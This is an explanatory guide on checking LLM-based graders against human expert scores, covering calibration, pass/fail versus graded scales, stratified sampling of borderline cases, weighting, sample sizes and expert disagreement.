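# Validating model-based graders against human labels, including intermediate cases

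## What a model-based grader is and why it must be checked against people

A model-based grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a language model that scores the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use graders when outputs, such as chatbot replies, legal arguments or research summaries, are too varied for an ordinary program to score and too numerous for people to read. How suitable a grader is for this work depends on how closely its scores match those that qualified people would give. Developers can find this out only by having people score some of the same outputs and comparing the two sets of scores.

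Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares model-based graders with code-based and human graders. Code-based graders are programs that run a test suite or compare an answer with an expected string. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for automating the work. A model-based grader uses a language model, which can mark free-form answers in large numbers. Its scores can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it closely against human experts.

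### How a grader produces a score

A grader's input has at least three parts: the task given to the system under test, the system's output, and a rubric, which describes what earns each score. The developer puts these into a prompt, the language model writes a reply, and a program extracts the score from it.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an invented example. A researcher asks a model where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. Her rubric runs from 1, for an answer completely off the topic, to 10, for deep understanding. An answer that says only that they chose the areas with the fewest bullet holes earns about a 3. A 9 or 10 also requires the reason, that aircraft hit in those areas often did not come back. She marks 100 answers by hand, finds it very slow, and gives the job to a model-based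 grader, along with her rubric and a few marked examples.

Some graders also receive a reference answer written by an expert. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a German law benchmark, gives its grader the exam task, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. The grader scores ten dimensions separately, including the correctness of the result, the legal grounding and the application of the law to the facts. The scores add up to at most 100 points, and 50 is a pass.

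A model-based grader's scores depend on its model version, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold, and decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, therefore defines all of these together as the instrument to validate. A developer who validates a grader and then rewrites its prompt has a new, unvalidated grader.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-output grading, in which the rater scores one output for a property such as helpfulness, from pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. A pairwise comparison does not show whether either output is good enough, since the winner may be a poor output that beat a worse one. The methods in the following sections are for single-output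 grading, so pairwise studies provide only indirect evidence about them.

### Two meanings of calibration

The advice to calibrate a grader is ambiguous, because the word has two established meanings.

In one sense, a grader is calibrated if its scores match the expert scale, so that a 4 from the grader means the same as a 4 from an expert. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes a common way to do this, which is to leave the language model unchanged, collect a small set of outputs that people have scored, and use them to learn a rule that converts the grader's raw scores into human-aligned ones.

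The other meaning of calibration is that a grader's stated probabilities match how often experts pass the replies. For example, experts should pass about 80% of the replies to which the grader gives an 80% chance of passing. If experts pass 60% of all replies, a grader that states 60% for every reply is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good replies from bad ones. A grader that only gives scores can match the expert scale exactly without stating any probabilities.

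In what follows, calibration means matching the expert scale.

### Four uses of a score

Suppose a company is testing an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. Experts score each reply from 1 to 6, and a reply passes if it scores at least 4, which is called the threshold. A reply's expert score may come from one qualified person or combine the scores of several.

Intermediate replies, which are partly right or borderline, are harder to grade than plainly useless or plainly excellent ones. As a typical case, Anthropic describes a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and says it has done meaningfully better than an agent that fails immediately. One expert might give it a 3, which fails on this scale, and another a 4, which passes.

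Here are five replies with their expert scores and the scores of two imaginary graders.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Mean | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Grader B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 |

Grader A is severe, with a bias (the average of grader score minus expert score) of −1. Grader B has a bias of 0. Which grader is better depends on what the company wants the scores for.

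Grader A ranks the five replies correctly, so a company that only wants to read its worst replies first can use it as it is. Harshness doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every reply. Grader B swaps two of the replies.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a grader errs at the same rates on every system, this is enough to recover the order of the systems when there are only two score levels, but not when there are three or more. With pass and fail alone, such a grader gives the best system the highest pass rate, provided it passes good replies more often than bad ones. On the 1-to-6 scale, the order can be wrong. Suppose a grader always turns an expert's 4 into a 3 and leaves 2s and 5s alone. One assistant earns a 4 from the experts on every reply, for a mean of 4. Another earns 2 on half its replies and 5 on the rest, for a mean of 3.5. The grader's means are 3 and 3.5, so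 it ranks the worse assistant first, even though it never put two single replies in the wrong order.

Evidence on how well graders rank systems is mixed. Nagl and colleagues had six models grade the same answers from 12 AI systems, and the rankings from the other five correlated with the main grader's at 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an identical order. These correlations measure only agreement among graders, however. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five graders with human votes on nine systems, where answers were compared two at a time. The two best graders each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. The worst ordered 15 differently, close to the 18 expected by chance.

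If the company blocks every reply that scores below 4, the grader's score for each reply only has to fall on the same side of that threshold as the expert's. Grader A wrongly fails Reply 3. Grader B is unbiased, but it misclassifies both of the replies next to the threshold.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this error on the same scale and with the same cutoff, using student essays that trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. Before any calibration, the share of all essays that a grader failed but the human rater had passed ranged from 11% to 86% across graders, with a median of 66%. For a second trained human held to the same standard, the share was 4%. The analysis was exploratory, used one person's scores as its standard, and covered essays written by students rather than AI systems. The figures therefore should not be carried over to other tasks, but these limitations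 do not easily account for such a large gap between the graders and the second human.

Correlation with human scores, the usual summary, would not have revealed the problem either. On a second set of essays, in Portuguese, the twelve graders' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged but can change which essays pass a threshold.

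A grader's scores can cause trouble even when they are close to an expert's. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) reports a grader that scored answers from 0 to 5 against an expert's reference answer. On 100 responses that an expert had also scored, it matched the expert exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. That is good enough for many purposes, but a one-point error can turn a 3 into a 4.

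Often a company only needs the pass rate or mean score for a set of replies, and nobody will act on any single reply. Errors in opposite directions then cancel. If a grader wrongly passes a share *a* of all replies and wrongly fails a share *b*, the share of wrong decisions is *a* + *b*, but the pass rate is off by only *a* − *b*. Grader B's pass rate and mean are both exactly right. Grader A's pass rate is 40%, while the experts' is 60%.

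Guerdan and colleagues therefore use a different measure for each purpose. When a grader is used to filter content, they measure how often it reaches the same decision as people. When it is used to estimate how common a property is, they measure the difference between its rate and the rate from human labels. A grader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One of Sunkavalli's graders, after a form of recalibration, wrongly failed 14% of the Portuguese essays and wrongly passed another 14%. These errors cancelled out, so its pass rate was correct to within rounding even though more than a quarter of its decisions were wrong.

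Without such luck, the pass rate itself will be wrong. The six graders in the study by Nagl and colleagues ranked the systems similarly, but their pass rates for the same answers ranged from 58% to 88% at a fixed threshold of 50 points.

A company deciding whether a better assistant is worth twice the price needs to know how much better it is. A constant bias cancels out when one system's average score is subtracted from the other's, so Grader A would still measure the difference correctly. A bias that varies along the scale or between systems does not cancel out. Score compression, in which a grader uses a narrower range of scores than the experts do, makes real differences look smaller than they are.

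*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, found that changing the grader raised scores by four to fifteen points. Every significant comparison kept its direction, so the conclusions about which version was better held up. But because the rise was uneven, the gap between two versions could change by as much as eleven points. The effect was larger on the German law answers, where the main grader put Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.3 points apart out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put them 24.6 points apart. There were only 15 answers per system, and the main grader was itself GPT-5.4-mini, which may or may not have affected the result. Either way, a buyer who relied on one grader would have learned little about the size of the difference.

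### Why a check on one task does not cover another

Testing the available models once and publishing a list of the reliable ones would save a lot of work. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) came close to attempting this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations, and had 11 language models repeat the annotators' work, usually from the same instructions.

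No model was consistently reliable. On graded scores, GPT-4o had the highest average rank correlation with people, at 0.50. Its correlations ranged from 0.82 on the reasoning steps in solutions to school mathematics problems to 0.17 on one set of translations. Results also varied with the property being judged, and different models did best on different properties. All the models agreed better with non-expert annotators than with experts, and better on human-written text than on machine-generated text. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a grader against human judgments of the particular task before using it.

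Newer models have long since replaced the ones in that comparison, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, so its figures don't show how well a current grader would do. But the reasons for checking a grader on each task still apply. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders, including leading models from early 2026, on three benchmarks of pairwise comparisons. Eleven of the 21 moved four or more places in the ranking between one benchmark and another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on a set of human preferences and twentieth on a set of questions with objectively correct answers. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, so choosing a grader may be getting less risky as models improve. Nagl and colleagues' study also found the same weakness on machine-written text. Its main grader's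 correlation with human reviewers was 0.76 on solutions that people had written, alone or with AI help, and 0.64 on solutions by AI systems, though the second figure comes from only 15 solutions.

A second grader cannot take the place of people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three graders and three human annotators score the legal reasoning of language models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the graders and 0.09 among the annotators, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet each grader correlated only weakly with the annotators' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Graders with similar habits can agree because they make the same mistakes. However, the annotators barely agreed with one another, so their average is itself an unreliable standard and may account for part of the mismatch.

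## Choosing the scale and the cases, with the middle of the range covered

To check a grader, a developer needs a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both the experts and the grader have scored. The developer should choose the scale before the cases, because changing it later usually means collecting the labels again. A fail label doesn't record whether the reply was useless or a near miss, so nobody can convert it to a score from 1 to 6 afterwards. Converting a score from 1 to 6 into a pass or fail is easy, provided the threshold falls between two levels.

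### Pass/fail or a graded scale

Many practitioners prefer pass/fail labels to 1-to-5 ratings. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that annotators using such ratings disagree over neighbouring points such as 3 and 4 and choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a difference takes more cases. Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* reports trouble calibrating both people and graders on these scales. Yan uses pass/fail for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and, for subjective ones, comparisons that allow ties.

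Replacing a scale with pass/fail labels does not remove annotators' disagreements about neighbouring points. Experts who are split between a 3 and a 4 will still disagree about whether the reply passes, and their labels will no longer show that they were only one point apart.

The argument that pass/fail labels need fewer cases is doubtful as a general rule. Splitting bell-shaped scores into pass and fail at the middle discards about 36% of the information about their average, so comparing two pass rates takes roughly 57% more cases than comparing two mean scores. Pass/fail needs fewer cases only if annotators use the graded scale so erratically that the noise outweighs this loss.

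Pass/fail suits a company that will only block a reply or send it. Experts can label quickly, and every label bears directly on the decision. But replies that would score 1 and 3 on a finer scale get the same label, so the company cannot tell whether the grader's mistakes are near misses or gross errors. Asking experts to mark their close calls recovers some of this information.

A company that wants to know how much better one assistant is than another needs a graded scale or some other form of partial credit. Each level needs a written description, and the two levels on either side of the threshold need the clearest ones. On the 1-to-6 scale for customer support, a 3 might mean that the reply identifies the problem but the customer will have to write again, and a 4 might mean that the reply solves the problem with flaws the customer can ignore.

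A grader can fail on a fine scale and still be good enough on a coarse one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what language models do when users disagree with them, and uses a grader to sort the outcome of each claim into four categories. On responses where two human annotators agreed, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the categories into two, based on whether the model kept or dropped its claim, raised the figure to 85.2%.

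Part of that rise is automatic, because merging categories can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Cohen's kappa gives a fairer comparison because it corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people and a panel of graders labelled the same 100 observations. The paper's main result depended only on the cut between permissive responses and all others. At that cut, kappa between the two people was 0.68, compared with 0.56 on the full scale. The panel's kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.71 with one annotator but fell from 0.82 to 0.81 with the other. A coarser scale therefore often helps, but not always, and a developer with graded labels can calculate agreement on both scales.

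### Whether the range of numbers matters

A developer who chooses graded scores still has to pick a range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each person and model scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers then compared the people's average score for each item with the models' average using the intraclass correlation. It is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if the two groups order the items differently or if one group is harsher.

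| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

This is only a weak reason to choose 0–5. That scale beat 0–100 by 0.013 on 150 items, and the best scale changed with the task. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, 0–100 did best, at 0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5, while 0–10 did best on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Raters could also give fractions on all three scales, so the experiment compared ranges and does not show whether six whole-number levels work better than eleven. A single grader also does worse than the average of six. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.816 and Mistral 7B 0.596.

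More usefully, the study found that a model's scores do not carry over well from one scale to another. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. Average agreement was 0.96 on moral choices but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. Newer models may well be more consistent, but on an open-ended task, the model's scores should still be compared with experts' again when the range changes.

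### Partial credit from many pass/fail items

Experts can also split a task into small requirements, mark each as met or not met, and add up the results. If identifying the problem, verifying the customer and processing the refund carry weights of 1, 1 and 2, the support agent that completes only the first two steps earns half the credit. This method keeps the simple decisions that practitioners like and still allows intermediate scores.

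*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a large scale. In this OpenAI benchmark, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. Its rubrics break each replication into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 pass/fail items in total at the ends of the branches. Each item concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's, and the score at the top is the replication's overall score. An agent that writes correct code but fails to run it therefore gets some credit.

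The researchers built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to validate their grader. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the grader's verdict on each item with their own. The chosen grader, based on o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives the grader finds). A grader based on o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. Both models date from around the start of 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

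An F1 of 0.83 on single items does not show how accurate the total scores are. The o3-mini grader's accuracy was also 0.83, so suppose a grader judges 83% of met items and 83% of unmet items correctly on a rubric of 100 equally weighted items. A submission that meets 50 items gets 50, because the errors cancel. One that meets 90 gets about 76, and one that meets 10 gets about 24. Random mistakes therefore pull the scores of good and bad submissions towards the middle. If all 17 mistakes on the submission that meets 50 items were wrong passes, it would get 67. A developer who uses this method should compare both the grader's totals and its item judgments with those of experts.

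Each of these detailed rubrics took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's authors. A smaller rubric is often enough. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, has two to four pass/fail items for each response. Its grader agreed with people on 82.6% of judgments, while the people agreed with one another on 79.3%. However, the annotators could see the evidence the grader had given for its verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

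Adding up item scores works best where experts can list in advance what a good output contains. It works badly for flaws that no item covers and for fatal flaws, because a reply can earn most of the points and still give the customer dangerous advice. A requirement that rules out a fatal flaw should be a condition for passing, not just another item in the sum.

### Drawing cases from real outputs

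The calibration set should consist mainly of real outputs from the systems and tasks the developer will use the grader on. A simple random sample represents these outputs well but wastes expert time. If 10% of an assistant's replies are intermediate, experts must label about 100 random replies to get 10 intermediate ones.

The alternative is stratified sampling. The developer gives every output a provisional score, sorts the outputs into groups (strata) by that score, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The provisional score can come from the grader, a different model or a quick human reading. For the assistant with a threshold of 4, the developer would draw more heavily from replies with a provisional 3 or 4 than from the rest. If replies needed a 5 to pass, the developer would have to oversample the middle of the scale as well as the 4s and 5s around the threshold.

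The provisional score is only a guess at which replies the experts will find intermediate. A lenient grader gives many of those replies a 5, so the developer should also draw many cases from the levels next to the middle. After the first batch of labels, the developer should count how many cases the experts rated intermediate and draw more from the strata those cases came from.

Systems differ in how many borderline outputs they produce, so a sample chosen by score alone may come mostly from one system. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. The researchers sampled 135 answers for each type of score, 15 from each of nine models. They spread each model's 15 evenly over the grader's score levels and then over scientific fields and task types. A script with a fixed random seed drew the sample, and the experts' sheets omitted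 the model's name and the grader's score.

### How the mix of cases changes the result

A sample with extra intermediate cases gives a different agreement rate from the one in ordinary use, even though the grader is the same. Suppose a grader makes the same pass/fail decision as the experts on 95% of clear cases and 60% of intermediate ones. If 90% of real replies are clear, its overall agreement is

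0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%.

In a calibration set with two-thirds clear and one-third intermediate cases, it is

⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 60% = 83.3%.

The 83.3% applies only to the calibration set. To estimate agreement in real use, the developer weights each case by its stratum's share of real outputs divided by its share of the sample. Each clear case gets a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.667 = 1.35 and each intermediate case 0.10 ÷ 0.333 = 0.3, which restores the 91.5%. The weights must be based on the strata the developer sampled from, because those are the groups whose real sizes are known. The developer therefore has to record how many outputs each stratum contained and how many of them went to the experts.

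The weighted figure of 91.5% doesn't show that the grader is wrong on two out of five intermediate cases. The results should include separate rates for the intermediate cases and the rest, alongside the overall rate.

Differences this large occur in practice. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used a panel of five graders to label the actions of AI agents as safe or unsafe. To compare the panel with human labels, they chose 84 actions that included both unanimous and split verdicts. The panel's label matched the human label on 37 of the 38 unanimous cases (97%) and 29 of the 46 split cases (63%). The overall figure of 79% depends on how many split cases the sample contained. If the panel were unanimous on four-fifths of all actions, the weighted figure would be about 90%, and if it were unanimous on half, about 80%.

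Correlations also depend on the mix of cases. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), graders scored whether two database entries referred to the same thing. People gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 and non-matching pairs an average almost eight points lower. The graders' rank correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92, but when the two groups are that far apart, a grader can correlate well with people just by telling them apart. A calibration set made only of excellent and useless replies would inflate a grader's correlation in the same way. The paper also points out that human scores for the matching pairs hardly varied, which by itself lowers a rank correlation within that group.

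Scores in a sample spread evenly over the scale usually vary more than those of real outputs, which tends to raise the correlation. The developer should therefore apply the weights when calculating the correlation as well. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to choose cases for labelling, includes a stratified-sampling baseline that spreads cases evenly over the grader's scores and uses the sample's own correlation to estimate that of the whole dataset. This is risky if the real scores bunch together.

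### Adding cases on which two graders disagree

A second grader costs little to run, and its disagreements with the first point to difficult cases. Sending only these to the experts would miss any errors the two graders share. A validation in *Damage Predicts Recovery* included both kinds of case. Two graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, marked 3,000 answers to financial questions as correct or incorrect, and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the 2,748 answers on which the graders agreed, without seeing the graders' verdicts or which model had written each answer.

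Each disagreement therefore counts as one answer, and each sampled agreement counts as about 11. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. The human sided with DeepSeek in about three-fifths of the disagreements.

These figures show where DeepSeek's mistakes were. It was wrong on 8.6% of all answers. The graders disagreed on 8.4% of answers, and DeepSeek was wrong on about two-fifths of those, or roughly 3.4% of all answers. The other 5.2%, about 60% of its mistakes, were answers where the graders agreed but were both wrong. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed all of these. Without weighting, the 504 labels would have given DeepSeek an agreement rate of about 77%, far below its real rate.

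The design is worth copying, with two reservations. One of the paper's authors supplied all the labels used as the standard. Also, an equal split is better suited to comparing two graders than to finding mistakes they share, which requires more labels on cases where the graders agree.

Adding graders does not remove the need for those labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that correlated errors can leave a large panel of graders with only a few effective votes. In the study by Shang and colleagues, unanimous safety labels were usually right, with one mistake in 38. At that rate, a benchmark with thousands of unanimous cases would still contain many mistakes.

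### Errors that the grader's own scores conceal

Using the grader's score to form strata has solid support if the aim is to estimate average error with few human labels. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting when a grader would misjudge how relevant a document is to a search query. The grader's label usually predicted errors better than its confidence in that label, because graders make more mistakes on some labels than on others.

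Merlo and colleagues drew cases from each stratum in proportion to its size until the estimate of the average error was precise enough. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, this cut the number of human labels needed on one collection from about 1,045 to 246. Adding the grader's confidence saved up to about 85% of the labels. On the same collection, though, estimating kappa took more labels with stratified sampling than with random sampling, at least 1,782 instead of 1,298 for Mistral 7B. The researchers attribute this to the uneven strata, since the graders had put over 85% of the documents into one stratum.

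Finding a grader's worst errors is harder. Some are terrible replies that get high scores, and a developer who trusts high scores will check few of those replies. Suppose the grader gives a 5 or 6 to 700 out of 1,000 replies, and 14 of those confidently promise a refund that the company does not offer, which experts would score as a 1. If the developer samples 20 of the 700, the chance of drawing none of the 14 is about two in three. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the developer would need to sample roughly 135.

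Weighting does not fully solve the problem. It keeps the estimate right on average over many possible samples, but a developer has only one sample. The estimate is 0 if that sample contains none of the bad promises and 35 if it contains one, because each sampled reply stands for 35.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models checked sentence pairs from BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, and had to flag a category of problem that human judges found in 5.5% of the pairs. A panel of three models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of all pairs, but flagging nothing would have given 94.5% agreement. The panel found only 11% of the problem pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. About one in 20 of the pairs the panel did not flag were problem pairs.

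The remedy is to form some strata from features that do not depend on the grader, such as the topic, the length of the reply, the system that wrote it or whether the customer complained. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) did this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* when they calibrated a grader of chatbots' conversational style. Their 36 cases covered every combination of three chatbot personas, four subject areas and three stages of a conversation. One case per combination ensures variety but is far too few to show how the grader does on any one combination. A developer should also include some replies drawn entirely at random, in case the errors follow a pattern nobody anticipated.

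Other methods instead save human labels by relying on the grader. For example, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to groups where the grader predicts people's judgments well. This is a sensible way to make an estimate more precise once the developer knows where the grader is reliable, but the developer needs another way to find that out.

### Making intermediate cases when real ones are scarce

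Sometimes the outputs a developer needs are rare or missing. The sampling plan in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, called for three outputs from each of 64 combinations of model, dataset and type of explanation. Fourteen combinations had no incorrect predictions to sample, mostly because the models were more than 99% accurate on those datasets. The researchers used correct predictions instead and documented the exceptions. A developer who needs to test the middle of the scale has to produce the missing cases some other way.

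Running an older or smaller model on the same tasks produces more flawed replies, and the flaws occur naturally. *Eugene Yan outlines a 3-step process for effective LLM product evaluations* reports that Yan favours this approach and warns against relying only on synthetic defects. However, weaker models also tend to write worse, so a grader can reach a good agreement rate with human labels by penalising clumsy prose. That cue is missing when a strong model makes a subtle mistake in fluent text.

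The developer can create partial solutions by stopping an agent early, removing a step from a finished answer or asking someone to complete part of a task. The replications in JudgeEval were partial solutions. Starace and colleagues wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. Partial solutions suit tasks with many steps, but they over-represent omissions. A missing refund is easier to notice than a refund of the wrong amount, so the grader may seem more accurate than it is. In addition, when expert code is modified, whatever remains of it is of expert quality.

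**Edits of graded severity.** An editor takes a good reply and makes one version with a trivial error, one with a moderate error and one with a serious error. Since everything else stays the same, these versions show clearly whether the grader's score drops as the error gets worse. But real intermediate replies often have several mild faults at once, such as vagueness, a missed detail and a doubtful claim, rather than a single error in an otherwise excellent reply. Edits can also change more than the editor meant to. When Shang and colleagues made variants of their test scenarios, they kept a variant only if reviewers agreed that the intended feature had changed and the others had not.

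Experts must score all of these cases without knowing how they came about. An editor who plants a "moderate" error is guessing at its severity, and the experts may consider it trivial or fatal. Using the intended severity in place of the expert score would test the grader against the editor's guess.

Constructed cases also aren't drawn from real use, so no weighting can make them represent it. They help improve the grader and test whether it detects a particular kind of flaw. The estimate of how often the grader agrees with experts should come from real outputs, even if only a few of those are intermediate.

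### How many cases, and which to hold out

Common advice is to label a fairly small number of outputs. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail, plus 15 to 20 new ones for a final test. hamel.dev's *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* suggests labelling 100 outputs and dividing them. This is enough to find a bad prompt or a vague rubric, but not to measure agreement in the middle of the scale.

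For an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either way. At 60% agreement, this gives:

| Intermediate cases | Interval, in percentage points either way |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 92 | 10 |
| 369 | 5 |

With 10 intermediate cases, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with true rates from about 30% to 90%, so the developer cannot tell whether the grader is worse than a coin toss or very good. The 46 split cases in the study by Shang and colleagues give a margin of about 14 points either way, which is enough to show that the panel did much worse on them than on the unanimous cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

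A small sample can still rule out a poor grader, though it cannot show that a good one is reliable on borderline cases. If a grader agrees with the experts on only 2 of 10 intermediate cases, its true agreement rate is unlikely to be much above 50%, and the developer can reject it without collecting more labels. This matters in fields with few experts. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shortage for software in old programming languages such as COBOL, and proposes a framework for assessing graders with few human labels.

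These sizes apply to the held-out cases, the part of the calibration set that the developer never uses to adjust the grader. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the grader agrees with the experts on a set of cases, some of the changes will fit quirks of those cases. Agreement on them will then overstate agreement on new cases, so the developer needs fresh cases to measure the real improvement. Suppose a developer wants 92 intermediate cases in the held-out part and another 92 for adjusting the grader. If half of the replies that look intermediate are intermediate, experts will have to score about 370 of them, plus the clear cases. At five minutes each, the 370 alone take about 31 hours.

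A held-out set of 20 cases might contain only four intermediate ones. Even with all 20, agreement on 18 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 97%.

The developer should split each stratum at random so that both parts cover the whole scale. Related cases, such as edited versions of one reply or several replies to one customer's question, have to stay in the same part, because a held-out case is no longer fresh if a related one was used to adjust the grader. Any example in the grader's prompt belongs to the adjusting part. Reani and colleagues used their 36 cases as examples for the grader, so they measured its agreement with people on a separate set.

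If labels are very scarce and an automatic procedure adjusts the grader, the developer can use cross-validation. The procedure learns from four-fifths of the cases, the developer measures agreement on the remaining fifth, and the process repeats with a different fifth until every case has been tested once. This does not work when a person has rewritten the prompt after reading all the cases, because no unseen cases remain. For the same reason, a developer who changes the grader after studying its errors on the held-out cases has to collect new held-out cases before measuring agreement again.

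## Getting expert scores for cases on which experts disagree

Experts disagree most about intermediate replies, and for several different reasons. A developer who simply averages their scores loses track of those reasons.

### Three kinds of middle score

Suppose four experts score two replies on the 1-to-6 scale, where 4 is a pass. One reply gets 3, 4, 3, 4 and the other gets 1, 1, 6, 6. Both have a mean and median of 3.5, and two of the four experts pass each reply. They differ only in spread, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

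A grader that gives both replies a 3 is half a point from the mean each time. It is within a point of every expert on the reply scored 3, 4, 3, 4, but two or three points from every expert on the other reply, which none of them thought was mediocre.

If four experts score a reply 3, 4, 3 and 4, the reply is probably partly right, and the experts probably see the same strengths and faults but weigh them slightly differently. If they score it 1, 1, 6 and 6, they probably hold opposing views. For example, the assistant may have refunded a customer a week after the deadline, which two experts consider good service and two consider a breach of policy.

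A middle score can also come from a rubric that can be read in more than one way. Suppose the rubric asks whether the reply solves the problem, and the reply explains how to claim a refund on the company's website. It deserves a 2 if "solves" means that the customer has the money, and a 5 if it means that the customer knows how to get it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a rater can find several ratings reasonable, and traces it to missing context and incomplete definitions of the property being rated. Indeterminacy differs from disagreement between people because one person can see both readings, and it can exist even when experts agree perfectly. If all four experts happen to prefer the strict reading, they all give a 2, and the reply looks like a clear failure.

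To tell these cases apart, the developer can ask each expert for a score and for every other score that would also be defensible.

| Reason for the middle score | Scores chosen | Scores each expert would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is partly right | 3, 4, 3, 4 | All four accept 3 or 4 |
| The experts hold opposing views | 1, 1, 6, 6 | Two accept only 1, two accept only 6 |
| The rubric has two readings | 2, 5, 2, 5 | All four accept 2 or 5 |

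All three replies have a mean score of 3.5. Asking experts for a short written reason with each score also helps, mainly because it exposes plain mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence.

### A labelling procedure

An expert here is someone the company would trust to make the decision without a grader. For refund replies, that is an experienced support agent who knows the policy, and probably not the engineer who built the assistant.

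Validating a grader against laypeople's labels instead of experts' can make it look more accurate than it is. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts and GPT-4 to pick the better of two AI-written summaries or declare a tie. Two people without medical training jointly judged the summaries of the shorter, simpler texts. On those texts, GPT-4 agreed with the lay pair 64% of the time and with the majority of the experts 51% of the time. When GPT-4 and the lay pair preferred a different summary from the experts, it was often because of fluency or surface detail, whereas the experts put clinical accuracy first.

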